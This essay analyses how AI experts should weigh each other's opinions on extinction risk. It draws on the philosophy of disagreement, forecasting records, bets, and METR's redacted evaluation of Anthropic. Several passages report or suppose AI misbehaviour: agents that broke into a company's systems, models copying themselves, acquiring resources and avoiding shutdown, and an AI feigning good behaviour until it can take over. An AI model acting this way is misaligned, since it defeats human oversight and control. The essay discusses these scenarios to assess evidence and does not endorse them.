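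*The bias blind spot* reports a follow-up study in which participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In a later set of experiments, *I AM Being Fair*, the experimenters induced people to favour someone they liked, and these people reported that liking had not influenced them. Other participants were told about the bias and asked to correct for it, but failed to do so. These results are discouraging for Cowen and Hanson's hope of a rational core that corrects for its own biases.

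In the review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin gives two main reasons for the blind spot. People look for bias in themselves by introspection, but bias mostly works outside awareness, so they find none and conclude that they are unbiased. They also take their own perceptions to be objective, so when someone sees things differently, they look for whatever is distorting that person's view. Disagreement alone can therefore lead them to suspect bias.

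Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* that people perceive those who disagree with them as biased, and that this perception helps to explain why they deal with them in more hostile ways. The hostility then makes the other side look more biased, and Kennedy and Pronin call the result a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Alexander and Pinker's exchange fits this description fairly well.

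None of these participants were chosen as experts on AI, and expertise may make people more careful. The experiments make a charge of bias weaker evidence, but they don't show that any particular charge is false, since both sides in a dispute may well be biased. Suppose an expert would accuse an opponent of bias 90% of the time if the opponent was biased and 75% of the time if not. An onlooker who thought bias 50% likely should raise that only to about 55% on hearing the accusation. The details behind an accusation, such as a shareholding or a misquotation, can be much stronger evidence.

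### The independence requirement

Philosophers have tried to state which reasons for discounting an opponent are fair. The best-known rule comes from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When a person is deciding whether to change her belief about a claim in light of someone else's, she should judge how far to trust the other person's belief without relying on the reasoning behind her own. The rule is meant to exclude arguments like "She disagrees with me, but I am right, so she is wrong, and I can ignore her," which a novice could use to dismiss every expert in a field.

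In Christensen's main example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Nearly everyone agrees that the first friend should now be much less sure of $43. She cannot use her own answer as evidence that her friend made a mistake.

A pessimist who argues that LeCun must have been captured because he denies the obvious is assuming the danger is real and inferring that something must be wrong with anyone who denies it. An optimist does the same if he concludes that pessimists belong to a cult because their view is absurd. Each uses a disputed conclusion as evidence about the people who dispute it, so neither has yet found a reason to discount the other.

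The sceptic in the earlier example also broke the rule. She started out equally suspicious of two experts and ended up trusting the reassuring one more. If she had set her own view aside and judged them as if the danger were 50% likely, she would have been 67% suspicious of both.

Finding a view absurd can sometimes be a fair reason to discount it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007), two friends work out each person's share of a dinner bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Before doing the arithmetic, the first would have agreed that if her friend's answer struck her as insane, the friend had probably made the mistake. She can therefore trust her own answer. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has been wrong about half the time when this happened before, she has no more reason to trust her own answer than her friend's. LeCun finds Amodei's fears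 crazy, and many pessimists find LeCun's calm incredible, so incredulity favours neither side.

Elga argues against giving one's own opinion extra weight by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose that each time they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she was right. After a hundred disagreements, she will think she was right about seventy times and is therefore much the better judge. But she has only observed that they disagree. A pessimist who becomes more confident that she is the better judge with each optimist she meets is making the same mistake.

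### Where the requirement runs out

Christensen argues that his rule sometimes lets a person stay confident when someone disagrees with her. Suppose she does the restaurant sum on paper, checks it several times with a calculator and keeps getting $43, and her friend reports having done the same and got $45. She should barely lower her confidence. Two careful people with calculators almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably joking, drunk or unwell, and she can rule these things out for herself more easily than for her friend. The rule allows this reasoning because she could have done it before seeing the bill. Experts who are nearly certain about AI cannot use the same argument, because nobody has a method for forecasting extinction that is as reliable as a calculator. Christensen points out that people almost never disagree about the matters on which such certainty is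 reasonable.

A person may also find that a stranger disagrees with her about everything. Christensen compares people to almanacs, of which 99% are right 98% of the time and 1% are almost always wrong. The reader is sure that hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on a yes-or-no question, she should be about 60% confident that hers is right. If it also contradicts hers on a second, unrelated question, her confidence about the first should rise to about 93%, because the stranger probably has a bad almanac. This conclusion depends on her starting out surer of her own almanac than of the stranger's. If she is equally sure of both, she should stay at 50% however many times they disagree. Each side in the AI dispute is sure that it is not the one with the bad almanac, so each could use the argument to dismiss the other.

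A man in a foil hat might think that only people in foil hats can think straight. He would dispute nearly all of another person's beliefs, leaving her almost nothing neutral with which to judge him. If she had to give ground to anyone she could not independently show to be a worse reasoner, she would have to give ground to him. Christensen therefore prefers a weaker rule, that she should give ground to the extent that she has independent reasons to think the other person is as well-informed and as likely to have reasoned correctly as she is.

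Elga reaches a similar result for Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of these connected questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann sets all the connected questions aside, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgement. Elga concludes that Ann need not suspend her belief about abortion.

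If the AI dispute is like the one between Ann and Beth, each side is entitled to keep its opinion. The two disputes are alike in some ways, because experts who disagree about extinction also tend to disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether machines will seek power and whether people can correct mistakes in time. But the two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed on much, including how capable AI would probably become this century. Hinton and LeCun share a field, a prize and decades of common work. Under Christensen's weaker rule, such people have strong independent reasons to take each other seriously.

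The requirement remains in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to it and proposes a replacement that avoids them. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, acknowledges that a general policy of giving ground also runs into trouble when someone disputes the policy, because anyone who follows it would have to give ground on whether to follow it. He would therefore exempt disagreements about disagreement, which looks awkwardly like the privilege each side in the AI dispute claims for its own view. But a person can doubt the general policy and still accept that "they are wrong, so they are biased" is a poor argument.

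### Kelly and Yudkowsky on standing firm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to the requirement that equally reputable people who disagree split the difference. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person weighs it correctly and reaches 0.2, while another, with an equally good reputation, weighs it badly and reaches 0.8. If both must move to 0.5, they end up with the same credence although only one of them reasoned well, which Kelly finds implausible. He thinks that what it is reasonable to believe depends on what the evidence supports, so the person who weighed it correctly may keep her view, or at least move less than halfway.

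In his second case, two people reach credences of 0.7 and 0.9 from evidence that supports 0.2, then compromise on 0.8. It would be strange to call 0.8 rational just because they agreed on it. By deferring to each other, AI experts could likewise converge on a figure that their evidence doesn't support.

Christensen accepts Kelly's verdict on the second case. Taking proper account of a colleague's opinion does not repair a person's earlier mistakes, so the two can still be irrational at 0.8. But he thinks the person who correctly reached 0.2 should move much further toward her colleague's opinion than Kelly says. He compares her to a subject in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that ruins algebraic reasoning without her noticing. Even if she has solved her problem correctly, she ought to doubt the answer, because she would feel just as clear-headed if the pill were active. A colleague's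 disagreement is a similar warning, and she cannot answer it by going over her reasoning again, because the warning is about that reasoning.

If Kelly is right, either the pessimists or the optimists may be entitled to hold firm, but nobody can tell which without settling whether AI is dangerous. A pessimist who cites Kelly in her own defence is only repeating that she thinks her reasoning is good. Still, Kelly's view gives her a reason to go back to the evidence about AI, which she might be tempted to neglect if she followed Christensen's rule.

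Yudkowsky objects to epistemic modesty, the policy of giving one's own reasoning no more weight than that of other people who seem equally capable. He answers Hanson that every chain of justification has to end somewhere. A person who had to abandon every belief with an imperfect origin would have none left, because the faculties she used to choose replacements would also have an imperfect origin. So she should not give up a prior merely because bias helped produce it. If she has a strong reason to think she knows better than most people, their disbelief is little evidence against her.

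Yudkowsky is right that modesty needs a limit, and Christensen concedes this in his reply to the man in the foil hat. But the man in the foil hat also believes he has a strong reason to think he knows better. The argument shows that someone could be justified in disagreeing with everyone else, but not that Yudkowsky is. To show that, he needs reasons his critics could check without first agreeing with him about AI.

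### Reasons that pass

Christensen remarks that the person with the calculator could have reasoned as she did before seeing the bill. This suggests that an expert can test a reason for distrust by asking whether she would have accepted it before she knew which side it would count against. The table applies this test to the reasons for distrust that experts give most often.

| Reason for discounting | Rests on the disputed reasoning? | What it supports |
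|---|---|---|
| They deny an obvious danger, or fear an absurd one | Yes | Nothing |
| Their view strikes me as crazy | No, but both sides can say it | Nothing, without a record of who was right in such cases |
| They are wrong about every related question | Yes, if those questions are also in dispute | Little |
| They profit from the view | No | A discount for people in industry, larger for optimists than for pessimists |
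| They learned it from one another | No | Counting a group as fewer independent opinions |
| They cannot state the other side's argument | No, if someone has tested them | A discount on their rejection of that argument |
| Their dated forecasts failed | No | A discount on the subjects of those forecasts |

Cowen and Hanson list signs of self-deception, including self-interest, emotional arousal, informal analysis and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. They warn that a self-deceived person will choose whichever sign makes the opponent look worse. A pessimist is likely to mention LeCun's company, and an optimist the pessimists' social circle. Both reasons may be sound, but an expert who applies only the one that counts against her opponents is still favouring herself.

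### Forecasting records

Dated forecasts are the best of these grounds for discounting the other side, because they can be checked against what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more, so a pessimist can fairly trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. She can also trust Pinker less on this, since he had partly admitted misjudging it.

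The optimists have an example too. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that it had been too fast. An optimist can fairly expect the project's other dates to be too early. But he should also trust the project somewhat more, even if he disagrees with it, because people who cared more about alarm than accuracy would have little reason to publish a result that weakens their case.

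These records mostly concern the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the dispute. The optimist in the earlier example reaches about 0.03% by giving each of five steps to extinction a 20% chance. One of those steps is that AI will far surpass people this century. If his poor record persuades him to raise that step to 90%, his total rises to only 0.14%. To move him much further, a pessimist would have to show that he is also a poor judge of what such machines would do and whether people could stop them. No forecaster has a record on those questions yet. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already accepted that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work, and their median estimate was still 0.12%.

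If experts compare forecasting records only after the results are in, each side will pick the forecasts that the other got wrong. Bets on checkable predictions, which Pinker prefers, avoid this because both parties choose the question before they know the answer. A few successes on related questions are also weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because a forecaster who always predicts rapid progress will look wise in a period of rapid progress, however he arrived at the prediction.

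### How much discounting these reasons allow

The reasons that pass the test justify a discount, but only a modest one, and an expert with an extreme credence needs a larger one. As calculated earlier, if they have a common prior, an optimist at 0.12% can give a trusting pessimist at 20% at most a 0.6% chance of being reliable. He might point to her circle of friends, her institute's funding and the early dates in *AI 2027*. Even if these persuaded him that she was only 10% likely to be reliable, which would be harsh, his credence should still be at least 2%, more than sixteen times what it is.

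The same arithmetic applies to the most extreme pessimists. Yudkowsky's credence is above 95%, so he can give at most a 5% chance that LeCun's figure is the one the evidence supports. He could cite LeCun's company and LeCun's poor predictions about language models, but he also has to discount the half of respondents to the AI Impacts survey who gave 10% or less, and most of them were academics without a company to protect. A pessimist at 20% needs much less doubt about the other side. A doubt of about 40% was enough in the earlier example, and the superforecasters' record on AI progress partly justifies that much doubt.

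Low credences are harder to defend in this calculation because even a small chance that a confident pessimist is right adds a lot to a tiny number. Christensen's weaker rule doesn't require an expert to give in to anyone who names a high figure, since she need only move towards people she has independent reason to think reliable. Optimists have such reasons in the case of Hinton and Bengio, whose competence in the field nobody disputes and who have no AI company to promote. An optimist who stays far below 1% must either find a fault in their judgement other than their being worried, or explain why the way he came to his prior was more likely to lead him to the truth.

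## What experts and onlookers can conclude without mutual regard

The agreement theorem makes a lasting disagreement irrational only if the people involved share a prior and have mutual regard. Many AI experts lack that regard for their opponents, so nobody can use the theorem to show that they are reasoning badly. But a pessimist can't conclude from this that she is right, since an optimist could reason in the same way. The lack of regard also doesn't show that the accusations behind it are true. A false charge of hype can keep two honest people from learning from each other, as Arnheim's doubt about Diotima did even when she had made no mistake.

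Each side must also give some weight to an opinion it only partly trusts, and how much depends on the kind of doubt. If an optimist at 0.12% gives a pessimist at 20% even a 10% chance of being reliable, he should, as before, be at 2% or more. He might instead be sure that she has some evidence but think she greatly overrates it. Her odds are 208 times his. If he counts only a tenth of that difference, measured on a logarithmic scale, he multiplies his own odds by about 1.7 and moves to 0.2%. So an optimist can respect a pessimist a little and stay well below 1%, but he has to claim that she exaggerates, and roughly by how much, which is a stronger claim than saying he has doubts about her.

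Doubting a speaker gives no support to the opposite view. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard in court. The jury then has 80% support for his guilt, but the other 20% doesn't support his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. Lohn treats an expert's probability in the same way. If an expert says 20% and an analyst thinks the expert is 30% reliable, the analyst records 6% support for catastrophe, 24% support against it and 70% ignorance. Someone who dismisses the pessimists entirely should therefore become less certain about AI risk, not more reassured. A policymaker using this method still has to decide what to do about the 70%, whereas a Bayesian would divide it according to her prior.

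### Withheld regard and hidden regard

Suppose two experts start with a 10% probability of danger. The pessimist then finds evidence that favours danger by 4 to 1, which takes her to 31%, and the optimist finds separate evidence that favours safety by 4 to 1, which takes him to 2.7%. If they trust each other, each adds the other's evidence to their own and both return to 10%.

If the pessimist respects the optimist but he thinks she belongs to a cult, she moves her estimate to 10% and he keeps his at 2.7%. Only she is using all the evidence, but an onlooker who sees that she moved and he didn't may well conclude that her case was weaker.

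Now suppose that both respect each other but neither knows it. They still take each other's opening figures at face value, so they still reach 10%. But they lose whatever they could have learned from each other's replies, as Bob would have if he had thought Alice was ignoring him. An expert who thinks his opponent never listens will mistake her repeated 20% for stubbornness, even if she has studied his arguments and found a flaw in them. Her second 20% is then much better evidence than her first, but he doesn't know that she considered his arguments before repeating it.

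These two failures need different remedies. An optimist who distrusts a pessimist needs evidence about her, such as her forecasting record. Two experts who respect each other without knowing it only need to find out. Telling each other may not be enough, because praise can be mere politeness, and Alexander did not withdraw his accusation when Pinker praised his integrity. An expert is more convincing if she announces that she has changed her estimate and names the opponent who persuaded her. Her own side may dislike this, so someone who was only being polite would have little reason to do it.

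### Counting experts whose errors are shared

An onlooker who can't judge the arguments may learn little from counting how many experts agree, because the experts may be relying on the same evidence. Within a few weeks of METR's November report on Anthropic, three well-known pessimists sounded more alarmed. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo now took an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, and Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Zvi describes Kokotajlo's and Christiano's statements as responses to the METR report, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, so if the report is wrong, all three may be wrong for the same reason.

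Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose each of n experts gives an estimate whose error has variance v, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent experts would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the number of independent experts that the group is worth.

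| Experts | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,580 (the AI Impacts sample) | 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, twenty experts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and no number of experts provides more than two independent ones would. A camp of a hundred is equivalent to 1.98 independent experts and a camp of ten to 1.82, so the larger camp deserves hardly any extra weight. A twenty-first expert who shares the others' sources adds less than a hundredth of an independent expert, while one whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one, provided the onlooker weights her properly.

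Nobody knows r, the degree to which experts' mistakes go together. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, because experts also agree when they are all right. An onlooker can estimate r from forecasts whose outcomes are now known. In the 2022 tournament, both the AI experts and the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad years later than it did, so even opposing camps made some of the same mistakes. But one question isn't enough to determine r, and shared errors about the speed of progress may be a poor guide to shared errors about extinction.

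### A camp accused of bias

Critics accuse each camp of a bias its members share, and an onlooker usually can't tell whether they are right. She can assign each accusation a probability and see how much her own estimate depends on it. In the table below, the pessimists say 20% and the optimists say 0.12%. The onlooker ignores a camp's figure if the whole camp is biased, averages the two figures if neither camp is, and uses a guess of 1% if both are. To meet the independence requirement, she decides how probable each accusation is before looking at what each camp says about AI.

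| Suspicion of the pessimists | Suspicion of the optimists | Her credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.7% |

Her credence varies by a factor of five, while the camps' own figures differ by a factor of more than 160. Even if she is 90% sure that the pessimists are a cult, her credence is 2%, which is far above the optimists' figure and high enough to justify a lot of precaution. If the same policy makes sense at 2% and at 10%, she doesn't need to decide whether the accusation is true.

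The result depends on treating bias as all or nothing. If she thought that the pessimists always exaggerate a hundredfold, she would end up with a much lower estimate, but she would need a reason to believe that particular factor. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An estimate of 25% can come from someone who has weighed a lot of evidence on both sides or from someone who has almost none. The answers would also give people who accuse a camp of bias something more specific to challenge than a single number.

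### Bets on the end of the world

A bet requires less regard than a conversation, because a bettor only needs to trust the other person to pay. People with full mutual regard would hardly ever bet on a question of fact. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a version of this in 1982. If Alice and Bob have a common prior, Bob learns something from Alice's eagerness to bet, and once both have taken everything into account, one of them no longer wants to bet.

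A pessimist can't collect on an ordinary bet on extinction, because if she wins, both bettors are dead. The optimist therefore has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The bet is a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which Yudkowsky need not repay if everyone is dead. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation should accept only if he thinks the chance of never having to repay is above 35%. If his best rate elsewhere was 4%, 17% would be enough, and at 5.5% he could accept without being worried at all. So we can't infer Yudkowsky's credence from the bet without knowing his finances, and he joked that he was hoping to benefit from Caplan's record of winning his bets. If Caplan's alternative was a 2% return, the terms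 were good for him at any credence below 35%, so his acceptance doesn't show whether he was an optimist at 0.1% or a moderate pessimist at 20%.

Larger stakes would be more informative, but Caplan would then have to trust Yudkowsky to still have the money in 2030. Locking up the repayment in advance would not solve this, because the pessimist gains only if he can spend the money before the catastrophe. A mortgage on his house would work better because he could keep living there, but few pessimists would want to risk their home on this question, and few lenders would want to foreclose.

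Tyler Cowen, who wrote with Hanson about honest disagreement, has asked the pessimists why they are not shorting the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. He reasons that if AI is about to kill everyone, shares are overpriced, and people who really believed this would be betting against them.

The question is fair for a pessimist who expects years of visible disasters before the end. It has less force against one who expects an AI to behave well until it can take over, as in one ending of *AI 2027*. In that case, share prices might rise until the last day, and a short seller would go broke before being proved right. If prices did collapse on the last day, she would have no time to spend her winnings. A pessimist who thinks AI will become enormously powerful has more reason to buy shares in AI companies than to sell them,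 and some have done so. If she acts on her belief at all, she will more likely save less for retirement, which outsiders seldom see and which people do for many other reasons.

Bets on nearer events avoid these problems. If one person gives an event a 25% chance and another gives it 1%, the first can pay the second $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The buyer expects to gain $15 on average and the seller $9. A bet like this tests sincerity only if the stake is large for the person making it. A founder with billions could lose $1,000 on every forecast and still profit from the publicity. The bettors must also agree on who will decide whether the event has happened.

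### Cruxes fixed in advance

The 2023 adversarial collaboration produced a question that would suit such a bet, namely whether METR or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that theoretical arguments seldom changed the sceptics' views, though they said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would.

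Like a bet, a crux fixed in advance keeps either side from choosing the test after seeing the results. A single forecaster's predictions of when events will happen offer less protection. Zvi notes that even a well-calibrated forecaster who keeps updating will usually see events arrive later than the earliest median date he ever gave, and a hostile critic will quote that date.

The question still has four years to run. METR lists its reviews, investigations and evaluations by date in its *Updates*, and none of the summaries there up to 5 November 2026 includes such a finding. But the question looks less remote since OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems in July, an incident METR investigated. Such a break-in is one way to acquire resources, although it doesn't show that the agents could have copied themselves elsewhere or survived a serious attempt to shut them down. An optimist can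 blame the incident on a badly built sandbox, as LeCun did, while a pessimist can call it most of the way to a positive answer. The 2023 wording allows both readings because it covers the finding but not the events that lead up to it.

Even a clear answer would settle less than one might hope. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and, if it occurred, would put catastrophe at 1%. The chance of both is therefore 0.01%, a tenth of the sceptic's total of 0.1%. (The medians may come from different people, so this is approximate.) The other nine tenths come from futures in which no evaluator reports such a finding by 2030, so if 2030 passes without one, the sceptic should drop only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

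The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group. Several small cruxes might add up, but nobody knows how much their answers depend on each other.

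For a crux to work without mutual regard, both sides also have to accept the judge, and keep accepting it when the answer is unwelcome. When the participants argued in the spring of 2023, METR was still called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded. He was also one of the five safety researchers whose changes of mind the concerned group would have followed and most sceptics would have ignored. A sceptic who distrusts that circle could now reject a finding from METR for the same reason.

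### METR inside Anthropic

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving is private. An outside evaluator can examine it for the public, who then have to trust the evaluator but not the company. METR tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Four researchers saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

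The doubling in speed that METR reported applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. That index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

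Anyone can question these figures without doubting METR's honesty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

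The larger problem is that the public can't see much of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and under their agreement Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The researchers kept the right to reveal that it had done so and whether their findings depended on the missing material, which they did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A pessimist should find that a good reason, but it is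 also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text it covers.

So the public has METR's word, and whether that is better than Anthropic's depends on METR's record and independence. Its record is fairly good. METR (2026) publicly found in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

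METR also found that Anthropic's private and public statements differed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference, and an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic seems unlikely to have published it.

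The case against METR's independence is strong too. SE Gyges (2026), who rejects the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards of an accountant's audit. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require recusal in such cases.

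METR takes no payment for assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million, so it is not short of money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to come back. Reuters reported in October, in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Under a newer arrangement, Anthropic has given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

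These ties could bias METR in different directions, since dependence on Anthropic's goodwill would make it gentler and friendships among people who fear AI would make it more alarming. The finding supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and may have pleased investors shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, so we can't give it the extra credit we would give a statement against interest. However, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Their surprise is some evidence that they did not set out to confirm a fear.

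Zvi was puzzled that the report changed so many minds, since insiders had been giving the same warning for months. Someone who believed the insiders would have learned little from METR. The large reaction therefore suggests that many readers, including some pessimists, had discounted what AI companies and their staff said about their own progress and trusted METR more.

An onlooker can partly check METR's conclusion about Anthropic against other companies' results. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data about its own research later in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The difference may come from the companies or from their methods. METR is partly independent but relied on redacted evidence, while OpenAI was more open with its evidence but has an interest in the result. A reasonable reader might give some weight to both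 and conclude that the acceleration at Anthropic is probably real but of uncertain size.

An evaluator could win more trust from both camps if the camps chose its members. One researcher whom the pessimists trust and one whom the optimists trust could read the unredacted report and say whether they agree with its conclusion. If both agreed, readers in each camp could rely on the researcher they trust without having to trust the other camp. So far the company decides who gets access, and it could refuse to admit them. Zvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic instead. Members of Congress would then see the evidence, and the public would have to decide whether to trust Congress.
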